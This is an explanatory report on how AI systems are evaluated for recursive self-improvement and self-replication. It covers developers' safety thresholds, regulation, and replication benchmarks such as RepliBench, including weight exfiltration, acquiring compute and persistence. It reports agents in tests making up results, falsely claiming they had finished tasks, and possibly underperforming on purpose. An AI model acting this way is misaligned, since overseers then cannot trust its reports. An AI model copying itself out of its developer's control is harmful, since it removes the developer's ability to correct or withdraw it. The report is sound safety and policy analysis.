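# Evaluating AI systems for recursive self-improvement and self-proliferation

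## What are recursive self-improvement and self-proliferation?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system raises its own capabilities or builds a more capable successor, and the improved system then carries out the next round of improvement. In self-proliferation, often called self-replication or autonomous replication, an AI system copies itself to computing resources it did not have before and runs there. Both abilities often appear in accounts of how people could lose control of AI. A system that keeps improving may become too capable for safeguards designed for a weaker one, and stopping a system that has spread requires finding and shutting down every copy.

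Both definitions depend on what "itself" refers to, and current AI systems have several parts. A language model produces text, including computer commands, in response to an input. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned, and whoever has them can run the model. The software around the model, called its harness, consists of standing instructions, tools, a memory, and code that calls the model repeatedly. The model and harness together make an agent, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines as a system that pursues a goal by observing, acting and repeating until a stopping condition is met.

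### What a system can improve

An agent's harness is the cheapest part for it to improve. The harness consists of text and code, so an agent with access to its own files can edit it for little more than the cost of the model calls needed to write the changes. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, sold as a "self-improving AI agent", keeps a memory between sessions and writes its own "skills", which are reusable procedures that it can load later. The underlying model, which may come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, does not change.

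Changing a model's weights requires further training, which takes access to the weights, GPUs (specialised chips) and a signal that separates better behaviour from worse. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a commercial example of this. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with its Composer model, turns them into reward signals and uses those to adjust all the model's weights. It produces a new version every five hours.

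A successor trained from scratch is the most expensive of the three. A person or an AI system must choose the design, assemble the data and pay for the whole training run, which at the frontier takes the computing budget of a large laboratory. Even small models require substantial computing. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) trained a "child" model on the output of one of the smallest pre-trained language models. This took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and the child acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe a similar increase in research budgets, from API credits (payment for calls to someone else's model) for work on outputs, to GPUs for work on training, to laboratory-scale computing for frontier results in automated AI research.

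### When improvement becomes recursive

Suppose a coding agent often submits fixes that do not work, so it adds a line to its own instructions telling itself to run the tests first. If it then repairs more bugs, it has completed one round of self-improvement. The process becomes recursive if the improved agent, rather than a programmer, finds and installs the next change. The improved agent won't necessarily find that change faster than its earlier version would have. An instruction to run tests probably doesn't make the agent better at improving agents, and gains of that kind can add up without accelerating.

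Definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) differ in what they require. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote that it was "not there yet", mainly because its models were still worse than people at choosing goals. Chen and colleagues require a system to change the criteria of improvement as well as itself, with no fixed outside standard. They also distinguish "recursively" from "unboundedly" self-improving systems, since improvements can build on each other and still level off. Popular usage is looser. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, remarked that "RSI" seemed to have become OpenAI's "new AGI", referring to artificial general intelligence, an older term that is used just as loosely.

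Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers along two axes. The first is what the system improves, which can be its behaviour in use (including its harness), its weights through a training phase, the evaluator that defines "better", or the process of AI research. The second is how closed the loop is. A person may review every change ("human in the loop"), audit the outcomes of changes judged by an automatic signal ("human on the loop"), or play no part in validation ("closed loop"). The table applies these axes to the two products above, Google's AlphaEvolve (an agent that searches for better algorithms), and the future case in Anthropic's essay.

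| System | What improves | What judges the change | Who carries out the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | Skills and memory in the harness | The agent and its user | The agent, with the same underlying model |
| Composer | Weights | Reward signals drawn from users' behaviour | Cursor's training pipeline |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, some of them for Google's AI infrastructure | Programs that score each candidate | People, who build the next model |
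| "Closing the loop" | The successor model | The AI system | The successor |

The Hermes Agent row is hard to classify. The agent uses its old skills while writing new ones, so it literally carries out the next round of improvement. But the underlying model doesn't get better at writing skills. Chen and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. Composer's weights do improve, but Composer does not decide how to train its next version, so neither product is the kind of system people have in mind when they worry about recursive self-improvement.

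Nearly all of the surveyed papers describe bounded refinement against a fixed evaluator, with a person auditing the results. The closest Chen and colleagues found to an exception was a system that ran further training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention, though people had fixed its objective and the space of changes it could try. The count is limited as evidence because a single annotator sorted the papers, largely by keyword rules, and the survey could cover only published work, so it may miss the most advanced practice inside companies.

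### What counts as a copy

An agent can copy only its harness, or both its harness and its weights. Hermes Agent, for example, installs with one command and can call a model hosted on a company's servers. Installing it on a second machine would copy only the harness. The copy could remember, plan and act only while the company answered its requests, and the company could cut it off by closing an account.

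Copying the weights as well removes that dependence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that must be copied to the new machine: the prompts, the weights and the harness. The agent must then start the software that runs the model, after which the replica needs nothing from the original machine. An agent built on a hosted model ordinarily can't copy its own weights, because they stay on the provider's servers and it has no access to them. So when Air and colleagues tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, they gave them the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to install instead. This tests whether an agent can set up a working replica on another machine, but the replica runs a different model from the agent that created it.

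Copying a weight file takes almost no computing power, but the Qwen models that Air and colleagues used each needed one or two data-centre GPUs to run. Hintze argues that current models are so large that their covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

Some authors use a wider definition. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) defines self-replication as an agent creating additional instances of itself in response to pressures in its environment or the needs of its task. An agent that starts five more copies on servers already assigned to it would meet that definition but not the one used here, since it has gained no new resources.

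Hintze points out that replication alone never leads to improvement, because an exact copy of a model's weights is exactly as capable as the original. Improvement requires some difference between parent and offspring, as there would be if a model copied its weights and then trained the copy further. Hintze lists this combination as a possible mode of reproduction that would require one training run per copy, but did not test it.

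### Where the ideas come from

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that a machine of sufficient quality could be set to designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. His better-known version of this recursive argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings often drop this condition, though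 Vernor Vinge kept it when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

Good's argument implies a series of ever better machines but leaves open how large each improvement is and how long it takes. An explosion requires improvements that do not shrink too quickly, and critics have argued for years that returns diminish or that other constraints limit progress. Researchers still disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies.

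Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea a mathematical form. The machine that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed begins with a program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the quantity it should maximise:

*u* = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*) ]

Here *r* is the reward at each time step, *t* is the present, *T* is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given the state of the machine and its environment. The searcher produces pairs of a possible rewrite of the code and an attempted proof. It stops when it has proved that making the rewrite now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code alone. The machine then executes the rewrite. The design is recursive because the rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. The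 value of leaving the code alone includes the value of any better rewrite that the search might find later, so a successful proof also shows that it is not worth waiting for one. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

The Gödel machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove useful. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof in a given system, and limits of time and memory put many other proofs out of reach. Later designs dropped the proof requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Chen and colleagues discuss, keeps an archive of self-modifications and tests them on coding benchmarks. Such a system can act on far more ideas, but it can also be wrong about which ones helped.

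For most of this history nobody had a system worth testing, but by 2023 they did. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers should look for. One was "self-proliferation", which covered breaking out of a local environment, earning money to rent cloud computing, and finding ways to extract the model's own code and weights. Another was "AI development", which covered building new AI systems from scratch, adapting existing models for dangerous tasks, and making people who build such systems much more productive. This entry is broader than recursive self-improvement, because a model could meet it by helping somebody build an unrelated system. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several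 of the nine capabilities, but did not say which combinations would be worst.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation defines something harmful that a model might do and then tests whether the model can do it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described the practice in roughly those terms. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. Evaluators should also specify the actor, the harmful outcome and the obstacle that the model removes. In self-proliferation, the actor may be a person who launches the agent, or the agent itself.

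Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking a model to reason step by step could raise performance significantly. Earlier tests would have underrated it. Passing a sound test establishes that a model has an ability under the test's conditions, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since a better harness might have changed the result.

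Capability is also distinct from propensity, which is how readily a system does something that nobody asked for. Evaluators measure capability by telling the agent to replicate and seeing how far it gets, but to measure propensity they must leave that instruction out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a propensity test in which agents manage a service on a cluster of computers and receive an ordinary task that doesn't mention copying. The researchers watch whether heavy load or scarce resources lead an agent to replicate unprompted. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* makes the same distinction and warns that a high success rate at replicating on request is not the same as a high risk.

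Low propensity helps with accidents and with agents that act against their developers' wishes, but it does little about a person who deliberately builds a self-spreading agent. Shevlane and colleagues therefore propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

Evaluators must also decide whether to test the steps of a feat separately or together. A component test covers one step, such as obtaining a server or starting the copied model. An end-to-end test requires every step in a single run. If a feat had five steps and an agent managed each of them 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all five in about 33 percent of runs (0.8⁵). Real steps are not independent. An agent may run out of working memory halfway through or carry an early mistake forward, which lowers its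 chance of finishing. It may also find a route that skips a step it would have failed, which raises that chance. Component scores can therefore lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate end-to-end success, but they show where an agent gets stuck. Air and colleagues kept some of that information in an end-to-end test by recording eight milestones in each run, from finding the target's web application to receiving an answer from the replica.

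## Which levels of these abilities trigger safeguards?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy with such thresholds. All three have thresholds for automating AI research, which serve as their practical definition of dangerous self-improvement. They each once had a threshold for self-proliferation too, but have since removed it.

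### Thresholds for automating AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its "automated R&D" threshold nominally covers any field where very fast research could disrupt international security, such as energy or weapons development, but for now the company assesses only AI research. Either of two conditions meets the threshold.

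The simpler condition is that Anthropic's models can fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

The alternative is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which must meet four conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The pace must also be twice the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such contributions. Automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. And the trend must look likely to accelerate progress further if it continues.

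Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one. Because AI progress compounds, this squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, which together have the effect of a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in computing power. A company moving at twice that rate would achieve a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase in a year.

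Doubled progress is also different from doubled productivity, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for chips to run their experiments. The wording of version 3.0 could mean either, and Anthropic specified progress in version 3.1, in April 2026.

The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which slower growth in computing power would halve the rate of progress without AI, but AI tools restore the old rate. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It intends the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

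The words "observe or expect" matter because most evidence arrives late. Benchmark scores measure finished models, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind it is over. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) made this point after Anthropic reported in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the threshold. Acting on expectations can bring safeguards in earlier, but Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

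Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to less than it once would have. Under the original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include:

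- ambitious research projects on security
- logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for threats from staff and from AI systems themselves
- systematic assessments of its models' behaviour and tendencies
- risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews

The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. Under them, a developer should be able to make a strong case that neither state-backed attackers nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own, because if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development.

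Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a model past the threshold, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In most other situations a pause is optional. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

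The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for "AI Self-improvement". A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they could do in 2024. A model reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A superhuman research-scientist agent would be a leading indicator of this. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as that from o1 to o3 (two of OpenAI's reasoning models), in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

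At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls that protect the model from theft. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strictest consequence in the three policies. However, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

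OpenAI's Critical pace is much faster than the one that triggers Anthropic's threshold, so a laboratory could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far from OpenAI's Critical level. With Anthropic's illustrative baseline of a 9-fold gain per year, a full year at five times the normal pace would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold at double the pace. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts model generations and the two baselines differ.

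The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches "automation level 1" if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. The company pairs these with levels 3 and 4 on a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND, which ranks defences by which attackers they could keep away from a model's weights. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments. A model that automates AI research does that work inside the company, so a review only before public release may come too late.

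| Developer | Ability that meets the threshold | Pace that meets the threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacing all research scientists and engineers, within a factor of five of their cost | Double the baseline, largely through automation, with more acceleration likely | Planned security, logging and outside review; delay only in some cases |
| OpenAI, High | The equivalent of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | None | Security controls |
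| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Automating any team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | Substantially above historical rates | Security level 4 for ability, level 3 for pace, and safety reviews |

### How measurable the thresholds are

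OpenAI's lagging indicator is probably the easiest to check, because it compares weeks on a calendar with a fixed year. Somebody still has to decide which improvements count as a generation, though, and OpenAI names its own models. Anthropic's multiple is exact, but part of the comparison is with how fast progress would be without AI, which nobody can observe. Even people with access to much the same data can disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July, while Anthropic thought they had not.

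The ability thresholds are vaguer. Google DeepMind's "any team" could mean a single team at the company or every one of them, which would require very different levels of ability. A company also can't fully test whether its models could replace its research staff without letting the models try to do the work.

The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the term "superhuman research-scientist" on similar grounds. Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and OpenAI doesn't say what more a model would have to do to qualify. According to the essay, self-improvement was also the only tracked category for which GPT-5.5's safety documentation lists no outside evaluator. The essay also objects that OpenAI has never defined the Critical standard for safeguards. Read literally, this makes the halt more likely, because OpenAI must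 stop until the standard exists. But nobody can tell in advance what would end the halt, so OpenAI could write a standard it can already meet.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide what to do when they could not rule out an ability. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time, the full automation of entry-level AI research work. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. So it began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, without waiting for a clear finding that one had crossed the threshold. OpenAI faced the same problem in cybersecurity, where it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

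### How self-proliferation lost its threshold

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, made "autonomous replication and adaptation" a trigger for a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. A model would count as showing early signs of the ability if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks. This test is far more concrete than anything in the current threshold for research.

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, put replication and self-improvement into one tracked category, "model autonomy". A model would reach the category's Critical level if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction, copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, or carry out AI research entirely on its own. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

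In October 2024, Anthropic became the first to weaken its replication trigger, replacing it with a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would lead to further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not require the safeguards themselves. Anthropic said it had chosen replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that the ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3. The same revision added a threshold for AI research, because rapid advances there might outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks.

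The February 2026 rewrite dropped the checkpoint as well, and none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 mentions replication. The closest one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings that could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A model that copied its own weights out of Anthropic might meet this threshold, but only if someone could argue that the escape made a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, accordingly covers the security of the company's model weights among its defences against misaligned models.

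OpenAI split up "model autonomy" in April 2025. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Replication became a "research" category alongside hiding capabilities, evading safeguards and preventing shutdown, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk of harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI judged that replication did not yet qualify. It also limited the replication category to severe harm that a replicating model could cause without using capabilities from the tracked categories. Google DeepMind had left its level for self-copying out of the version of its safety framework published that February.

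The reasoning behind these changes is that copying does little harm by itself. A replica that can't hack or help build weapons mostly just uses up someone's computing power, and a model whose replicas can do those things should already have crossed another threshold.

But this argument leaves out the loss of safeguards when a model replicates. A developer can filter requests, monitor use and close accounts on its own servers, but those protections don't follow the weights to another machine. A model that falls short of the cybersecurity threshold might still spread among badly protected computers, and its developer could then no longer correct or withdraw it. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR found no decisive barrier to replicating agents building up a large population. Difficulty of measurement is also an unlikely reason to leave replication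 out, since evaluators can check whether a replica runs on the new machine. The companies have a better case that the early levels were too low, but that would be a reason to raise the threshold for self-proliferation rather than to have none.

### Public rules and proposals

Groups outside the companies have more often treated the two abilities together. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing with five red lines. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The red line on "autonomous replication or improvement" prohibits any AI system from being able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.

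The Beijing line is stricter than any of the company thresholds because it prohibits the ability itself, no matter how slow the improvement or how harmless the copy. Taken literally, it would rule out an agent that rewrites its own stored skills without asking, which Hermes Agent already does. The statement has no legal force, and a regulator that adopted its wording would need to add a minimum level of ability.

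The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models, and lists self-replication and self-improvement among the possible sources. Signatories set their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, so they must consider self-proliferation when they assess loss of control, but they can still decide what level of it is unacceptable.

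California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is similar in that respect. Large developers must publish a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow their own framework. The law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions neither replication nor self-improvement, but it includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also manage such risks from models they use only internally, which is where automated AI research would take place. According to GovAI, both the Californian and the European rules built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. However, Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for legal compliance, so the state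 cannot automatically enforce a threshold in a voluntary policy.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

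The provision closest to recursive self-improvement is a ban on systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". These characteristics include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity of a system to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. It also points out that the sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, because the bill relies on the word "greatly" to separate useful research assistance from runaway acceleration, and someone could go to prison for misjudging it. Anthropic has spent several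 revisions trying to draw the same distinction.

Casar has since favoured a narrower measure. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", and he then called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement a priority for the new Congress and said it might win some Republican support. Reason reports that when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to the broader bill.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six AI companies had reached a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Casar had already rejected voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, telling reporters that no other industry works that way.

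Anthropic's chief executive has called for legislation between these two positions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", along with risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the companies. The Russian news outlet RBC (2026) reported that he also proposed a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model. A regulator could enforce that pause mainly by checking dates. Limiting the pace of progress itself would require an agreed way to measure it, and the companies' thresholds do not yet share a baseline.

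## How are the separate steps of self-proliferation tested?

To spread without help, an agent would have to obtain its weights, find money or machines, set itself up on those machines and stay there. In 2023 no model could do all this in one run, and a test that every model fails can't show how close any of them is to succeeding. Evaluators therefore began by testing the steps separately.

### Early tests

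In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR (2023) tested agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability that Anthropic's first safety policy used as a trigger. They defined this as being able to earn money, buy computing power with it, install the agent's own weights and harness on new systems, and change strategy when one failed. They did not require the agent to steal its weights from its developer, because somebody else might leak or steal them first.

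"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" tested four agents, three built from versions of GPT-4 and one from Claude, and gave each agent one run at each of 12 tasks. The easiest task was finding a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was training a small open model to handle longer texts. The researchers picked tasks they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent able to replicate should pass most or all of them. Failure was therefore evidence that an agent could not replicate, but passing every task would not have shown that it could.

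The agents completed nine of the 48 runs, all on four simple tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, and looking up information on two websites. None got an open model running on a rented server, though one got partway. The agents repeated failed commands, invented results and understood their own situation poorly. One was told to make sure its harness always restarted, but it issued a command that would have shut the agent down if its real harness had been on that machine.

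When a model refused a task, the overseers rewrote the refusal as agreement because they wanted to measure ability, not willingness. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from being able to replicate, but did not rule it out for the next generation. Better harnesses or further training could change the result. The released version of GPT-4 had already done better than a pre-release version, even though OpenAI's extra training was meant to make it more helpful and less harmful, not better at replicating.

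A score of "not complete" also doesn't show whether an agent failed at once or nearly finished. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes two finer measures that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used in 2024. For the first, evaluators divide a task into ordered milestones. They run the agent ten times from the start of each milestone, with all the earlier ones already completed for it, so an agent that can't complete the first milestone is still tested on the fourth.

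The second measure is how much help the agent needs from a human expert, counted in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten bits are enough to pick one option out of about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If one model needs ten bits of help to complete a task and a later model needs only two, the later model is much closer to completing it alone, even though both fail without help.

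One of the self-proliferation tasks had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every one. Ten failures are too few to conclude that a success rate is zero, so Phuong and colleagues started by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at each milestone, then updated on the failures. Combining the four estimates, they put the chance of completing the whole task in one trial below 1 in 2,700, with 97.5 percent probability. Reaching a similar bound by running the whole task would take nearly 10,000 failures in a row. The milestone method needed only 40 short runs per model, but it assumes that success at one milestone is unrelated to success at the others.

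### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, began with a full list of what replication requires, drawn up using a modified form of fault tree analysis. Neither early study began with such a list.

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a plant or an aircraft might fail. They put the unwanted event at the top, ask what would have to happen for it to occur, and repeat the question for each answer until they reach events simple enough to test or estimate. They join causes with an AND gate if the event needs all of them, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. If two independent causes have probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability of the event is *a* × *b* for an AND gate and 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) for an OR gate.

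RepliBench's tree starts with the unwanted event, a model replicating successfully, and branches down to abilities that the institute can test. It has four main branches, which lead to 20 task families and 86 individual tasks (the institute's announcement also gives a total of 65).

| Domain | What the agent must do | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract model weights from a controlled environment | Weak against more realistic defences |
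| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power | Strong on cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments; no success at an identity check |
| Replicating onto compute | Deploy a working copy on new machines | Weak on the harder tasks |
| Persistence | Keep access to the machines and avoid coming back under human control | Weak at lasting deployments built from scratch |

In the "weight exfiltration" family, an agent has to move a set of weights from one server to another despite security measures. The institute varies the strength of these measures, so the results show whether a given model can move the weights and roughly which defences stop it. In "recursive replication", the agent deploys a copy of itself, with weights and a harness, on a network of machines. Evaluators then check whether the copy can deploy another copy in the same way. A copy that starts up but can't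 act would fail, so this is one of the more demanding tests of whether a replica works.

The institute ran its tests in a sandbox, an environment cut off from outside systems, and where possible used simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud providers. This keeps the tests from harming anyone, but it also removes many obstacles that might stop a real agent, such as a provider that changes its sign-up page or a bank that asks questions.

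RepliBench's main score is pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that completes a task in 6.7 percent of attempts, or one in 15, scores 50 percent, and one that succeeds in 30 percent of attempts scores 97 percent. The measure suits an attacker who can retry without penalty, but it overstates how well an agent would do if a defender would shut it down after its first mistake.

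The institute tested seven frontier models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of nine. Models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as choosing and renting a server of the right size. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but all failed the identity check, which required a convincing photograph of a made-up person and a matching identity card. The institute expected this to change soon because image generators had improved since the tests.

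Some failures probably did not come from a lack of ability. Models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. A low score can therefore mean that a model could not do a task or did not try, and deliberate underperformance would be even harder to detect.

### How the scores have changed

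The AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 task families and shows scores rising quickly. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60 percent. The institute doesn't name the models. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier result of 15 families out of 20, which counted families where at least one success in ten attempts was more likely than not.

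In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were still strongest at obtaining computing power and money and weakest at deploying copies and keeping access to the machines. This pattern matters more than the average score, because an agent that can rent servers but can't keep a copy running on any of them has not replicated. The AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. It later wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could do so, or that it would try without being asked.

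Two broader reviews agree that the evidence from such tests is limited. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, AI systems had shown abilities related to persistence only in certain laboratory settings and were still far from robust persistence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated how well individual studies support their conclusions. They found it reasonable to think that RepliBench measures abilities relevant to replication, but advised caution about how much of replication it covers and whether its results apply in the real world.

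Uuk and colleagues counted RepliBench as evidence against models being able to replicate. Another study they reviewed provided evidence that models could, so they called the case for autonomous replication "speculative". They use the word for conflicting or poor evidence, not for a low probability. Their review appeared in October 2026 but covers models only up to mid-2025. Scores rose from under 5 to over 60 percent in about two years, so a negative result from mid-2025 or earlier is weak evidence about current models.

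### Separate scales for copying and staying

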